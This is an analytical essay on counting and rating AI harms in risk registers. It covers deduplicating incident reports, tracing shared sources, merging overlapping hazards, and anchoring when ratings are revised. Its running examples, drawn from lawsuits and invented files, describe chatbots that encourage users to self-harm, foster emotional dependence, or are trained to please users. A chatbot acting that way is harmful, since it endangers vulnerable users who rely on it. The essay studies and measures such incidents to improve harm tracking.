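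OpenAI's statement was also the wrong kind of evidence for this count. OpenAI estimated how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT, which is a measure of exposure, but the software treated that estimate as a count of harmful conversations.

Duplicates were a bigger problem in the OECD monitor, where 77 matches for 2025 covered only three individual cases. The monitor groups news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about one event can become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart. A death, a lawsuit six months later and a settlement the following year could easily produce three entries for one case.

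Overcounting also distorts comparisons between years, because it rose from eight matches per individual case in 2024 to about 26 in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a database that overcounts some incidents probably still gives a reasonable minimum for most harms, because so many other incidents go unreported. This is plausible for totals built from individual cases, but it is a poor defence of the 10,014, most of which a language model inferred from general statements. The error had little effect on their conclusions, since their separate estimate for 2025 was about 4 million harmful conversations.

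### One record for each event

Editors of the AI Incident Database try to avoid counting the same event twice. Under the "many-to-one rule" in Atherton and McGregor's guide, they add a second outlet's article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response to the event's existing record. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice doesn't count as a second incident. Editors search for names, places, alternative spellings and distinctive phrases before creating a record, and ask for a review if they are unsure.

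According to Paeth and colleagues, the database held more than 3,000 reports on just over 750 incidents by 2024. Without the rule, each report would have counted as a separate incident, roughly quadrupling the total.

Composite narratives are harder to handle. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database indexed harms to society as incidents even when nobody could identify individual victims. They also noted that journalists often merge separate events into one story and leave out the details editors need to separate them. The October 2026 guide tells editors to file an aggregate study as an "issue" if it describes a pattern without identifying specific cases. This should keep some composite narratives out of future counts.

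The guide deliberately allows some overlap. A disinformation campaign can have one record while a notable deepfake within it has another, and the same article can support both. This helps people who search the database, but anyone who adds up the records may count the deepfake twice. Editors link such records as "related incidents", so researchers can check for overlap.

Sometimes there is no correct number of events. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this is one incident or one per family. A register can avoid the problem by stating the number of families affected instead of the number of records.

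The many-to-one rule also doesn't show whether reports share a source. Editors consider whether a source is independent and try to avoid rewrites that add no reporting, but the submission form has no field for where a report got its information. An incident with ten reports could have ten original sources or one. A "based on" field linking each article to the lawsuit or news agency story behind it would let users tell the difference.

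### Matching reports in drug safety

Drug-safety databases are too large for editors to compare every report by hand. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, held 44 million reports in January 2026. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010. Only about half had enough information to check, and 2.5% of those were duplicates. The share was 5% for reports of deaths and 11% for reports drawn from published literature, where several organisations may read about the same case and submit it separately. AI trackers rely mainly on published articles, many of them about deaths, so duplication is probably more common among their reports than in the average drug database.

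A few duplicates can matter a lot when cases are rare. If a database has two real cases and two companies report one of them, it holds three reports, which meets a common minimum for a statistical signal. Kiguba and colleagues cite a study in which 28 of 141 American reports linking quinine to a shortage of blood platelets were duplicates.

VigiBase uses a program called vigiMatch to find likely duplicates. For each detail on which two reports match, it calculates how much more probable the match would be if they described the same case than if they described unrelated ones. This likelihood ratio is higher for rare details. Suppose half of the reports in an AI tracker mention ChatGPT and one in 1,000 mentions a particular town. If duplicates always agreed on both details, a match on ChatGPT would double the odds that two reports describe the same case, while a match on the town would multiply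 them by 1,000. Mismatches lower the odds, especially for details that seldom differ between true duplicates, and missing details leave them unchanged.

*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the program. It extracts dates from written descriptions, accounts for how common each drug and side effect is in a particular country, and learns from labelled examples how heavily to weigh each clue. The team fed random pairs of reports to each version until it had flagged 100, and a doctor checked the flagged pairs. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were true duplicates. Recall, the share of known duplicates that the program found, varied between test sets.

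| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Older version, drugs | 41% | 24–53% |
| New version, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
| New version, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

For drugs, the new version was still wrong about 46 of the 100 pairs it flagged. An AI tracker could use a similar program to suggest duplicates, but a person should decide whether to merge them. Some pairs are difficult even for people, as the chance-corrected agreement between the doctor and a second team member was 0.67.

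Matching reports may be easier for AI incidents, because news stories often name the people and places that anonymised medical reports leave out. Kiguba and colleagues recommend giving each case an identifier that stays the same whenever someone passes the report on. For AI harm, a court's case number could often serve as this identifier.

### Curveball and the tracing of sources

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied heavily on the claim that Iraq had mobile facilities for making them, but after the invasion investigators found no evidence of such facilities. In 2005 a presidential commission examined the mistake in the Iraq chapter of its report, *Case Study*.

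Nearly all the information about the facilities came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and passed the results to the US Defense Department, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Three other people supplied one report each. The October assessment attributed the information to "multiple sensitive sources", which was true but concealed how much of it came from one man.

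The other three added little. One withdrew his account in 2003. In May 2002, the Defense Department issued a notice that another was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts began using it again in July. The third provided only a single report.

Counting reports from one source as if they were independent can greatly overstate the evidence. If each of 100 independent reports had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, together they would multiply the odds by almost 14,000. The analysts were misled without doing this calculation. According to *Case Study*, daily reports on one topic create an impression of confirmation even when they all come from the same source.

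Tracing a claim also involves checking whether the corroboration supports the allegation itself or only a surrounding detail. At a CIA meeting in December 2002, an analyst defended Curveball's information as detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. An operations officer objected that the corroboration showed only that he had been to the location, not that he knew of any weapons work there. Similarly, a provider's statement that a person had an account would confirm that the person could use the chatbot, but not that it encouraged self-harm.

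Identifying Curveball as the single source would not have revealed that he was lying. Someone still had to check his claims, but the Defense Department's collectors considered themselves a "conduit" and left that to the analysts. Records later showed that Curveball was outside Iraq when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a production site. The CIA recalled his reports in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion. An AI tracker can have the same gap if its editors leave verification to readers who assume the editors have already done it.

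Because a false report can stay in circulation, as the fabricator's did, a register should also record which sources each rating relies on. If a newspaper retracts a story, the register's owner can then find every rating that relied on it.

### Mistaking confirmation for duplication

Merging reports too readily discards evidence. Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise the odds from 1 to 9 (10%) to even (50%). An analyst who mistakenly dismissed the second report as a copy would stop at 25%.

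The older version of vigiMatch mistook separate reports for duplicates on a large scale. In one African country, it flagged 42,933 pairs among 19,042 reports. Barrett and colleagues checked 15 of the pairs and found no true duplicates. Keeping only one report from each flagged group would have removed 5,679 reports, or 30% of the country's total. The program calculated rarity from worldwide figures, so it treated combinations that were common locally as rare. Mass treatment campaigns also produce many reports of similar patients with similar dates. The new version flagged 409 pairs in the same country, and 6 of the 15 checked were true duplicates.

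Reports about chatbots may also look alike for innocent reasons. If an update introduces a fault, many teenagers could receive similar replies in the same month, and merging their reports would hide that pattern from investigators. Publicity about one case can prompt others to report real harm. The AI Incident Database can record a repeated failure as a "variant", a distinct event involving the same system and similar causes and harms. This keeps the events linked without treating two victims as one.

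Similarity is therefore weak evidence of copying. A shared case number, identical passages or the same unusual mistake is much stronger evidence. For example, the Florida judge's ruling in *Garcia* wrongly dated Sewell Setzer's death to February 2025, so an article with that date probably took it from the ruling. But an article can repeat a lawsuit and still contain new evidence if its reporter also read the full chat logs or interviewed another witness. The analyst should discount the repeated passages and keep the rest.

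### Tracing the sources in the invented file

Suppose an analyst reads the twelve press stories and three lawsuits in the invented file and traces them as follows.

| Event | Documents | Original sources |
|---|---|---|
| A | A lawsuit, two stories that repeat it and two by reporters who read the chat logs | The family and the logs |
| B | A lawsuit and four stories that repeat it | The family |
| C | A lawsuit and two stories that repeat it | The family |
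| D | One story based on an interview | The family |
| E | One story based on an interview | The family |

Tracing the five documents in Event B changes the rating a lot, because they all repeat the family's account and so count as one report. If the prior odds that the chatbot encouraged the person to self-harm are 1 to 9, and the family's account has a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability is 25%. Treating the documents as independent would wrongly give 96%.

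Event A has fewer independent reports than its coverage suggests, but better evidence. The logs can show what the chatbot wrote, and the second reporter provides a check on the first one's reading of them. But both reporters used the same copy of the logs, so neither could detect messages missing from it. If the family supplied that copy, the analyst should ask the chatbot's provider for its own.

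The five families are separate sources about separate events, but their accounts may not be fully independent as evidence for the broader entry, "conversational AI systems contribute to self-harm". If one law firm chose and prepared all three lawsuits, the complaints may resemble one another because of the firm's approach. With r = 0.5, the three would count as 1.5. That number is too rough to publish, but the analyst could add the facts behind it to the traceable account:

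Fifteen documents describe five events and trace to five families and one set of chat logs, which two reporters have read. One law firm prepared all three lawsuits. Nobody has compared the logs with the provider's records.

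## When overlapping hazards should share one entry

A risk register can count the same harm twice even after its owner has removed every duplicate report, because two entries for different hazards may rely on many of the same events.

### Why registers overlap

Entries often name different points in the same causal chain. A register might list a cause (developers train a chatbot to please its users), an event (the chatbot encourages self-harm) and a consequence (a user is injured). Each is a reasonable entry, but the same injury would count as evidence for all three.

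Merging entries by name would combine some unrelated risks and leave some identical ones separate. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) point out in *The AI Risk Repository* that "privacy" can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Other frameworks use different names for the same risk.

Slattery and colleagues built the MIT AI Risk Repository to bring these frameworks together. It opened in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 frameworks, according to its *Repository Update* (2025), and held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by March 2026. The growth came from adding frameworks, so it doesn't show that AI became more dangerous.

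The repository groups near-duplicates but doesn't merge them. The researchers recorded each risk as its source presented it, then filed it under the most relevant of 24 subdomains. If ten frameworks mention biased hiring software, the repository can have ten records of it. It also counts broad categories, such as "Privacy risks", alongside narrower ones, such as leaks of sensitive information. The total is therefore much larger than the number of distinct hazards. Keeping the records separate suits a reference work, because readers can see how each framework describes a risk and trace it to a page number. A register based on the list would first need to merge many of the records.

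Removing duplicate entries can take a lot of work. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 37,401 mentions of risk from the descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. Most were copies, and 3,588 remained after the team removed identical sections and used software to match similar phrases. The software had missed many duplicates, so one researcher reviewed the list by hand and another checked the deletions, which left 2,863. They kept a specific risk separate from a general one when the specific one added information, such as a fault in a particular model.

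The number of entries on a topic is also a poor guide to how much harm the topic causes. Rao and colleagues found that researchers concentrate on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together account for fewer than 15% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Press coverage influences which incidents that database contains, so the comparison doesn't prove that researchers have the wrong priorities.

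### Eight plus eight makes ten

Suppose a register has one entry for harmful chatbot replies and another for emotional dependence on chatbots. Each entry has eight events as evidence, and six of them appear in both.

| Events | Number |
|---|---|
| Harmful replies only | 2 |
| Both | 6 |
| Emotional dependence only | 2 |
| Total | 10 |

Adding the two entries gives 16, which counts the shared events twice. The correct total is

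8 + 8 − 6 = 10

The subtraction becomes complicated with three or more entries, so it is easier to give every event an identifier, combine the lists and count each identifier once.

Harmful replies fit the MIT repository's category "Exposure to toxic content", which covers harmful advice and encouragement. Emotional dependence fits "Overreliance and unsafe use", according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. The two categories are in different domains, so someone who looked for duplicates only within each domain would miss this overlap.

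### Merging or splitting

A merged entry would show the total of ten events, so readers wouldn't have to subtract the overlap. It would also combine the evidence, which helps when each separate entry has too few events to reveal a pattern. And it would make one person responsible for the problem. If a company's content team owns harmful replies and its product team owns emotional dependence, each may assume the other is investigating the six shared events.

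But the two hazards work differently. A filter could block a reply that encourages self-harm, but it wouldn't help a user who withdraws from friends because the chatbot is always kind. That problem might call for limits on session length or a less human-like design. If the hazards shared one entry, its owner could install the filter and mark the whole hazard as under control.

Pooling can also hide a rise in a rare harm. Suppose a merged entry on chatbots and mental health has 200 events one year and 210 the next, a rise of 5%. If self-harm accounts for 5 events in the first year and 15 in the second, the most severe harm has tripled while all other events have stayed at 195.

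Merging two entries makes most sense when they describe the same mechanism and the same harm, and would need the same remedy. Having many events in common is not enough, because one hazard may simply increase exposure to the other. Six of the ten events here involve both hazards, but this may be because dependent users have more conversations and so see more harmful replies. If so, a merged entry would omit a useful fact about how the harm occurs. Because the two hazards need different remedies, their entries should stay separate, with a link between them and a joint total of ten events.

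### Splitting a hazard can make it seem more likely

The number of entries can influence how people rate them. Tversky and Koehler (1994) argued in *Support Theory* that people can give the same event different probabilities depending on how it is described. In their experiments, people judged a possibility more probable when the description "unpacked" it into specific parts.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same effect among doctors. They described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last of these 50% on average. The others saw a list that also named appendicitis and two more conditions, and they gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities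 as the first group's "none of the above".

In another test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv considered a heart attack patient. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%. They added up to 164%, and all four were higher than the frequencies in published studies.

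Unpacking also changed decisions. When a case description mentioned five possible diagnoses for a patient with a headache and fever, 32% of medical students recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% when it mentioned only sinusitis.

The effect isn't universal. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated earlier experiments on a related effect, this time with 603 Americans. The way a question divided the possibilities influenced people's estimates in several scenarios, but less than in the original study, and two scenarios gave no consistent support for the effect. Support theory also predicts that estimates will add up to 100% when there are only two possibilities, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

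Splitting one hazard into five entries in a register may make it look more probable than a hazard with a single entry, even without new evidence. The same problem could affect surveys that ask experts to rate a fixed list, such as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's survey of 272 experts. But people can rate a broad entry too low because they forget some of what it covers, so splitting it sometimes makes the rating more accurate.

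Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. Raters could also estimate the probability of the broad hazard and of each of its parts, then check that the estimates are consistent. No part can be more probable than the whole. The probabilities of the parts can add up to more than that of the whole only if some of them can happen together, as harmful replies and emotional dependence can.

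### Variants and campaigns in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database has rules for grouping events, which a register can adapt for hazards. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, an event is a variant of another if it involves the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm. If nobody knows which system was involved, or the causes differ, editors should usually link the events as "related incidents" instead. They can give a repeated event its own full record when treating it as a variant would obscure who was involved, where it happened or how institutions responded.

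McGregor and colleagues proposed variants in 2022 because some systems produce far more incidents than editors can write up. Their example was facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. If reporters documented every Palestinian whom the system misidentified, each case could be a variant of the first. Variants would be numbered so that people could still cite each case. For example, AIID:500.3 would be variant 3 of incident 500.

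A campaign can have a single record if the same people used the same tools against the same targets for a common purpose. Editors usually prefer separate records if sources independently document different victims, dates or countries. They should not create a record for every post or image just because they can.

The three-part test suggests linking the two chatbot entries rather than merging them. The same chatbot may be involved and the harms may be similar, but one is caused by a harmful reply and the other by a growing attachment. The test is less useful for a broad hazard that involves many companies' systems, because requiring "the same system" would rule out almost every merge. A register could instead ask whether the systems share the feature that causes the harm.

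### Grouping without merging in drug safety

Drug regulators code side effects with the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which lets them group terms without losing the differences between them. MedDRA sorts terms into five levels, from very specific descriptions up to 27 broad classes, as O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025) explain in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*. The Australian regulator, the TGA, says analysts mostly work with "preferred terms", which each describe a single medical concept.

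A preferred term can belong to several broad classes, but one is always its primary class. Someone looking for every relevant report can search all the classes, and someone adding up terms can count each term once by using only the primary classes.

MedDRA also has standardised queries, which are saved lists of terms related to one medical condition. Analysts can search narrowly to get fewer irrelevant reports or broadly to miss fewer relevant ones. In April 2020, a special update added 68 terms for COVID-19. Terms for the infection went into the class for infections, and most terms for tests went into the class for investigations. A query released that September let analysts retrieve both groups together without moving the terms out of their classes.

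Different users can build different groups from the same terms. The US Food and Drug Administration has 104 groups of its own, and *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) used them to test software that builds groups automatically. An AI register could keep harmful replies and emotional dependence as separate terms and save a group called "chatbots and mental health". Someone studying companion apps could put emotional dependence in another group without changing either entry. MedDRA needs a permanent staff and two releases a year, but a small register could get much of the benefit from a fixed list of terms and a few saved searches.

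### Diagrams from cause to consequence

A cause-to-consequence diagram can show whether register entries describe separate hazards or steps towards the same harm. Analysts draw the causes on the left, the event in the middle and the consequences on the right, and can then place each entry on the diagram.

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the probability of sequences of failures that could damage a nuclear reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version in which assessors trace paths from a system's features to harm in society. The assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions.

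Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users become emotionally dependent on it in a year, that 2% of those users receive a harmful reply, and that 1% of those replies contribute to self-harm. The probability that a user follows this path is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. If the steps were three separate entries, adding their percentages would give 8%, which is not the probability of anything useful. The calculation also shows where a remedy would help, since halving any one of the three percentages would halve the harm from this path. Users who aren't dependent may receive harmful replies too, so the register would need a second path for them.

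The method is harder to apply to AI than to conventional engineering. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can combine the failure rates of a power network's generators, transformers and breakers, but modern AI systems don't divide neatly into such parts and can fail in ways that the diagram doesn't include. Chatbot harms can also form a loop, as when distress leads to heavier use, which adds to the distress. When the only evidence is a few news stories, the diagram may be more useful than the numbers.

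### Rating a merged entry

When a register merges two hazards, the stronger evidence for one can make the other look better established than it is. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% probability to the claim that harmful replies contributed to an injury in at least one of the ten events, and 30% to the same claim about emotional dependence. The probability that at least one claim is true is between 90% and 100%, and the probability that both are true is between 20% and 30%. If the analyst rates the merged entry simply as "very likely", readers may apply the higher figure to emotional dependence.

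The simplest solution is to rate each part on its own line, as in this invented entry.

| Part | Events | Main evidence | Confidence that the chatbot contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 8 | Full chat logs, with independent clinical reviews of most cases | Moderate |
| Emotional dependence | 8 | Families' descriptions of heavy use | Low |
| Whole entry | 10 | Differs by part | See each part |

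The same six events appear on both lines, but a chat log may clearly show a harmful reply and contain little evidence of whether the person had become dependent.

If the register's format allows only one confidence level, the entry should use the lowest level given to any part of what its title asserts, which here would be "low". The owner could avoid understating the better evidence by keeping the entries separate or choosing a narrower title.

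Merging can also misstate severity. If one part of an entry has severity 3 with moderate confidence and another has severity 5 with low confidence, a merged row that took the higher value from each column would read "severity 5, moderate confidence", which describes neither part.

### Keeping a merge reversible

The register's owner needs to be able to separate merged hazards if new evidence shows that the merge was a mistake, or if a new remedy works for only one of them.

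Merging entries can be hard to reverse, as the AI Incident Database's tool for merging duplicate names of companies, people and systems shows. When an editor merges two names, the software replaces every reference to the discarded name with the surviving one and redirects the old identifier to it. The redirect keeps old links working, but it doesn't show which incidents belonged to which name. Editors can't undo the merge through the ordinary interface. Atherton and McGregor tell editors who discover that they have combined two different organisations to stop editing and preserve the affected records, because the repair may require recovering data from the database itself.

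A register should instead keep the original entries, marked as retired, with their ratings, evidence and traceable accounts. The new entry should link to both and state who merged them, when and why. Each event should keep a label for the entry or entries it came from. In the chatbot example, two events would be labelled "harmful replies", two "emotional dependence" and six both, so anyone could rebuild the original lists.

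Labels should include a category's name and version as well as its number. In the March 2026 paper by Slattery and colleagues, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website swaps the two numbers. A register that stored only "4.2" could file a scam under cyberattacks and weapons.

Merging entries also changes a register's totals, even when the harm itself hasn't changed. If a register reported 16 chatbot events last year by adding up its entries, and reports 10 this year after merging them, the harm may appear to have fallen by more than a third. The register's owner should recalculate last year's figure from merged entries before publishing a comparison.

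## How a rating should change as evidence arrives

The owner of a risk register has to rate hazards before all the evidence is in, so many ratings will need revising. The new evidence should determine how far a rating moves, but people often keep the new rating too close to the old one, which psychologists call anchoring.

### Why first estimates stick

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel numbered from 0 to 100. Participants watched it spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The wheel's number was irrelevant to the question, but the median estimate was 25% when it stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

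People also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. Students shown 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, while those shown the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. An analyst who forms a view from the first three reports in a file of sixteen may anchor on that view in the same way.

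An initial figure can influence experts' estimates too. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale asked estate agents to tour a house and value it. The agents received the same information apart from the asking price. Those who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at about $68,000 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,000.

Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that first estimates constrain later ratings of AI risk in the same way. They add that teams building AI systems have reasons to prefer low ratings, since a high one may delay a launch or require spending on safeguards. If so, a low first rating will be harder to change than a high one.

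### When a rating should stay put

An earlier rating should have some influence on the new one because, unlike the number on a wheel in an anchoring experiment, it usually summarises real evidence. Suppose two analysts estimate how often a chatbot gives harmful replies to a certain kind of question. One has tested 10 conversations and the other 1,000, and both found harmful replies in 40% of them. Each then sees a new test in which 8 of 10 conversations had harmful replies. Pooling the results, the first analyst should move to 12 of 20, or 60%, and the second to 408 of 1,010, or about 40%. The second analyst's estimate barely changes because it already rests on much more evidence, not because of anchoring.

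A rating should also stay the same when the new evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, such as another article about a lawsuit that many articles have already covered. To check whether a rating has stayed the same for good reason or because of anchoring, a register's owner can give the whole file to several people who have never seen the old rating. One person isn't enough, because two reviewers often disagree about the same incident anyway.

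People misjudge the strength of evidence in both directions. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing*, describes two bags of poker chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue, the other with the reverse. Somebody picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and 8 are red. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red bag at 70% to 80%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so four more reds than blues give

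(7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6

or a probability of 97%.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) finds that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. In the main experiments, participants saw a draw from one of two decks of cards and judged which deck it came from. They overreacted when the decks were nearly alike, so that the draw revealed little, and underreacted when the decks were very different. The same pattern appeared in a more realistic experiment and in data from sports betting and financial markets. The paper's explanation is that people know which way to adjust their judgment but not how far, so they adjust it by a middling amount.

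Suppose a rater adds a harm to a register at 20% confidence and treats every new report as if it had a likelihood ratio of 4. The first report would raise the rating to 50%.

| New evidence | True likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Rater's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague news story | 1.2 | 23% | 50% |
| Authenticated chat log | 50 | 93% | 50% |

AI harm trackers receive many vague stories and few authenticated logs, so they may overreact more often than they underreact, even if underreacting to a good study would do more damage.

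### Forty years of the same range

Estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, are a well-known possible case of anchoring. In 1979 a panel of American scientists led by Jule Charney estimated it at about 3 °C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, based on results from two groups' climate models and an added margin for error. That range changed little until 2021.

| Year | Source | Range |
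|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney's panel | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 1990, 1995, 2001 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5 °C |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4 °C |

Van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and colleagues (1998) called the range an "anchoring device" in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy*. They argued that climate science had changed dramatically in two decades, and that scientists had kept the same numbers by adapting what the numbers meant. By anchoring they meant more than a mental bias, because a stable range also gave modellers, other scientists and policymakers something to agree on, which made it socially harder to change.

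The reply is that the evidence had not changed enough to justify a narrower range. The IPCC did raise the lower end in 2007, and lowered it again in 2013 after studies of observed warming pointed to smaller values. There is also a mathematical reason why the upper end was hard to reduce, which Roe and Baker (2007) set out in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*. A doubling of carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2 °C of warming by itself, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour amplify it:

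sensitivity = 1.2 / (1 − f)

Here f is the strength of the feedbacks. If f is 0.4, the warming is 2 °C. At 0.6 it is 3 °C, and at 0.8 it is 6 °C. Each equal increase in f adds more warming than the last, so better measurements of the feedbacks could leave the upper end of the estimate almost unchanged.

The range narrowed when researchers combined different kinds of evidence. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) used the physics of feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past. They estimated a 66% probability that climate sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9 °C, and the IPCC's 2021 range is close to this.

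Later history supports the reply, because the numbers changed once strong evidence arrived, but it doesn't answer the complaint about meaning. The IPCC attached no formal probability to the range in 1990 and called the same range "likely" in 2013, which changed the claim without changing the numbers. A register should therefore log changes in what a rating refers to, as well as changes in the rating.

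In the IPCC's guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that estimates can become anchored on previous values "to a greater extent than is justified". They suggest writing down private judgements before a discussion. This protects against group pressure better than against anchoring, because an author who already knows the published range can still anchor on it. They also ask authors to consider how earlier ranges evolved. It is probably safest to make a fresh estimate before looking up the old ones.

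### Undoing a withdrawn report

Suppose an analyst gives odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, to the claim that a chatbot encouraged a particular person to self-harm. A newspaper then reports that its journalist has read the chat logs and found such encouragement. The analyst gives this report a likelihood ratio of 16:

1/4 × 16 = 4

The odds are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A month later the newspaper withdraws the story because somebody had fabricated the logs. The analyst should divide the odds by 16, which returns the probability to 20%. A compromise of 50% would be too high, because it would still give the fabricated logs a likelihood ratio of 4.

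The rating should become the one the file would support if the report had never existed, which may differ from the old rating. Suppose an independent witness, with a likelihood ratio of 3, had come forward during that month. The odds would have reached 12 to 1, or 92%. Removing the newspaper's report lowers them to 3 to 4, or 43%.

The effect of a withdrawal on the rating also depends on the reason for it. If the newspaper withdrew the story only because it had no permission to publish private messages, the logs still count as evidence. If the provider's records show that the conversation never took place, those records are new evidence against the claim, and the probability should fall well below 20%.

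People find it hard to discard information they once believed. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave participants a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Participants who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did so less when the correction also gave another cause for the fire, such as arson.

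*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, corrections removed most of the effect of false information but not all of it. The remaining effect was a correlation of about 0.05, where 0 would mean complete removal. Corrections worked less well under three conditions that news about AI harm often meets together: the false information came from a credible source, people had heard it repeatedly, and the correction came late.

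An analyst who adjusts the rating down from 80% is therefore likely to stop too soon. It is safer to delete the withdrawn report from the list of sources, along with everything that merely repeated it, and recalculate the rating from scratch.

### How 272 experts revised their answers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. In the second and third rounds, they saw anonymous comments and charts of the group's answers, and could change their own answers.

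The main text of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the experts' judgements, such as an average 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years, but not how far the averages moved between rounds. MIT FutureTech's online chart, *Severity × Likelihood*, uses data from the third round. The clearest evidence of movement is in the comments the paper quotes in a supplement.

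One expert raised their rating of governments' and regulators' responsibility for systems that work worse for some groups to "highly responsible", reasoning that only they can set binding standards. Another changed their rating of AI users' vulnerability to privacy violations to "extremely vulnerable", because users cannot control what happens to their data after they enter it. Others read the same feedback and kept their ratings, including one who wrote that the majority view, which blames model developers for security flaws, "doesn't reflect reality".

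The two experts who changed their ratings cited arguments rather than new events. A colleague's argument can be a good reason to revise a rating, since it may point out something the rater had overlooked. But if the experts have all read the same few papers, a rater who moves towards the average may be counting the same evidence twice.

Even round-by-round averages would be hard to interpret. To save time, Saeri and colleagues pre-filled the later forms with each participant's earlier answers, which made it easier to keep an old answer than to change it. They could have measured the effect by giving a random half of the participants blank forms. Also, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. Suppose 100 people give a risk an average probability of 20%, and the 20 most worried, who average 40%, drop out. The average falls to 15% although nobody has changed their mind.

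The survey also illustrates two changes that a register could mistake for revisions. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at about 12% if governments and companies took practical precautions, compared with 21.5% if they did not. These estimates assume different conditions, so the lower one is not a revision of the higher. And after testing the survey on six people, the researchers raised the threshold for a "catastrophic" financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion. If a register raised a threshold this way between editions, some hazards would drop a level without becoming any less dangerous.

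### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Private ratings have the most research behind them. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments on Delphi surveys. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. They also did better than a simple average of separate opinions in twelve studies, worse in two, and tied in two, so sharing reasons anonymously seems to help. These experiments didn't test whether the method frees people from the influence of a published rating they all know.

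Hiding the old rating is a direct way to counter anchoring. The best evidence for anchoring comes from other fields, such as the study of estate agents. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. A colleague told them the prints were a notorious pair that the FBI had wrongly matched. Only one examiner still called the pair a match. Three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide. The sample is tiny, but the prints were the same both times. A small tracker can't re-rate everything blind, but it could re-rate its most severe hazards and a random sample of the rest this way.

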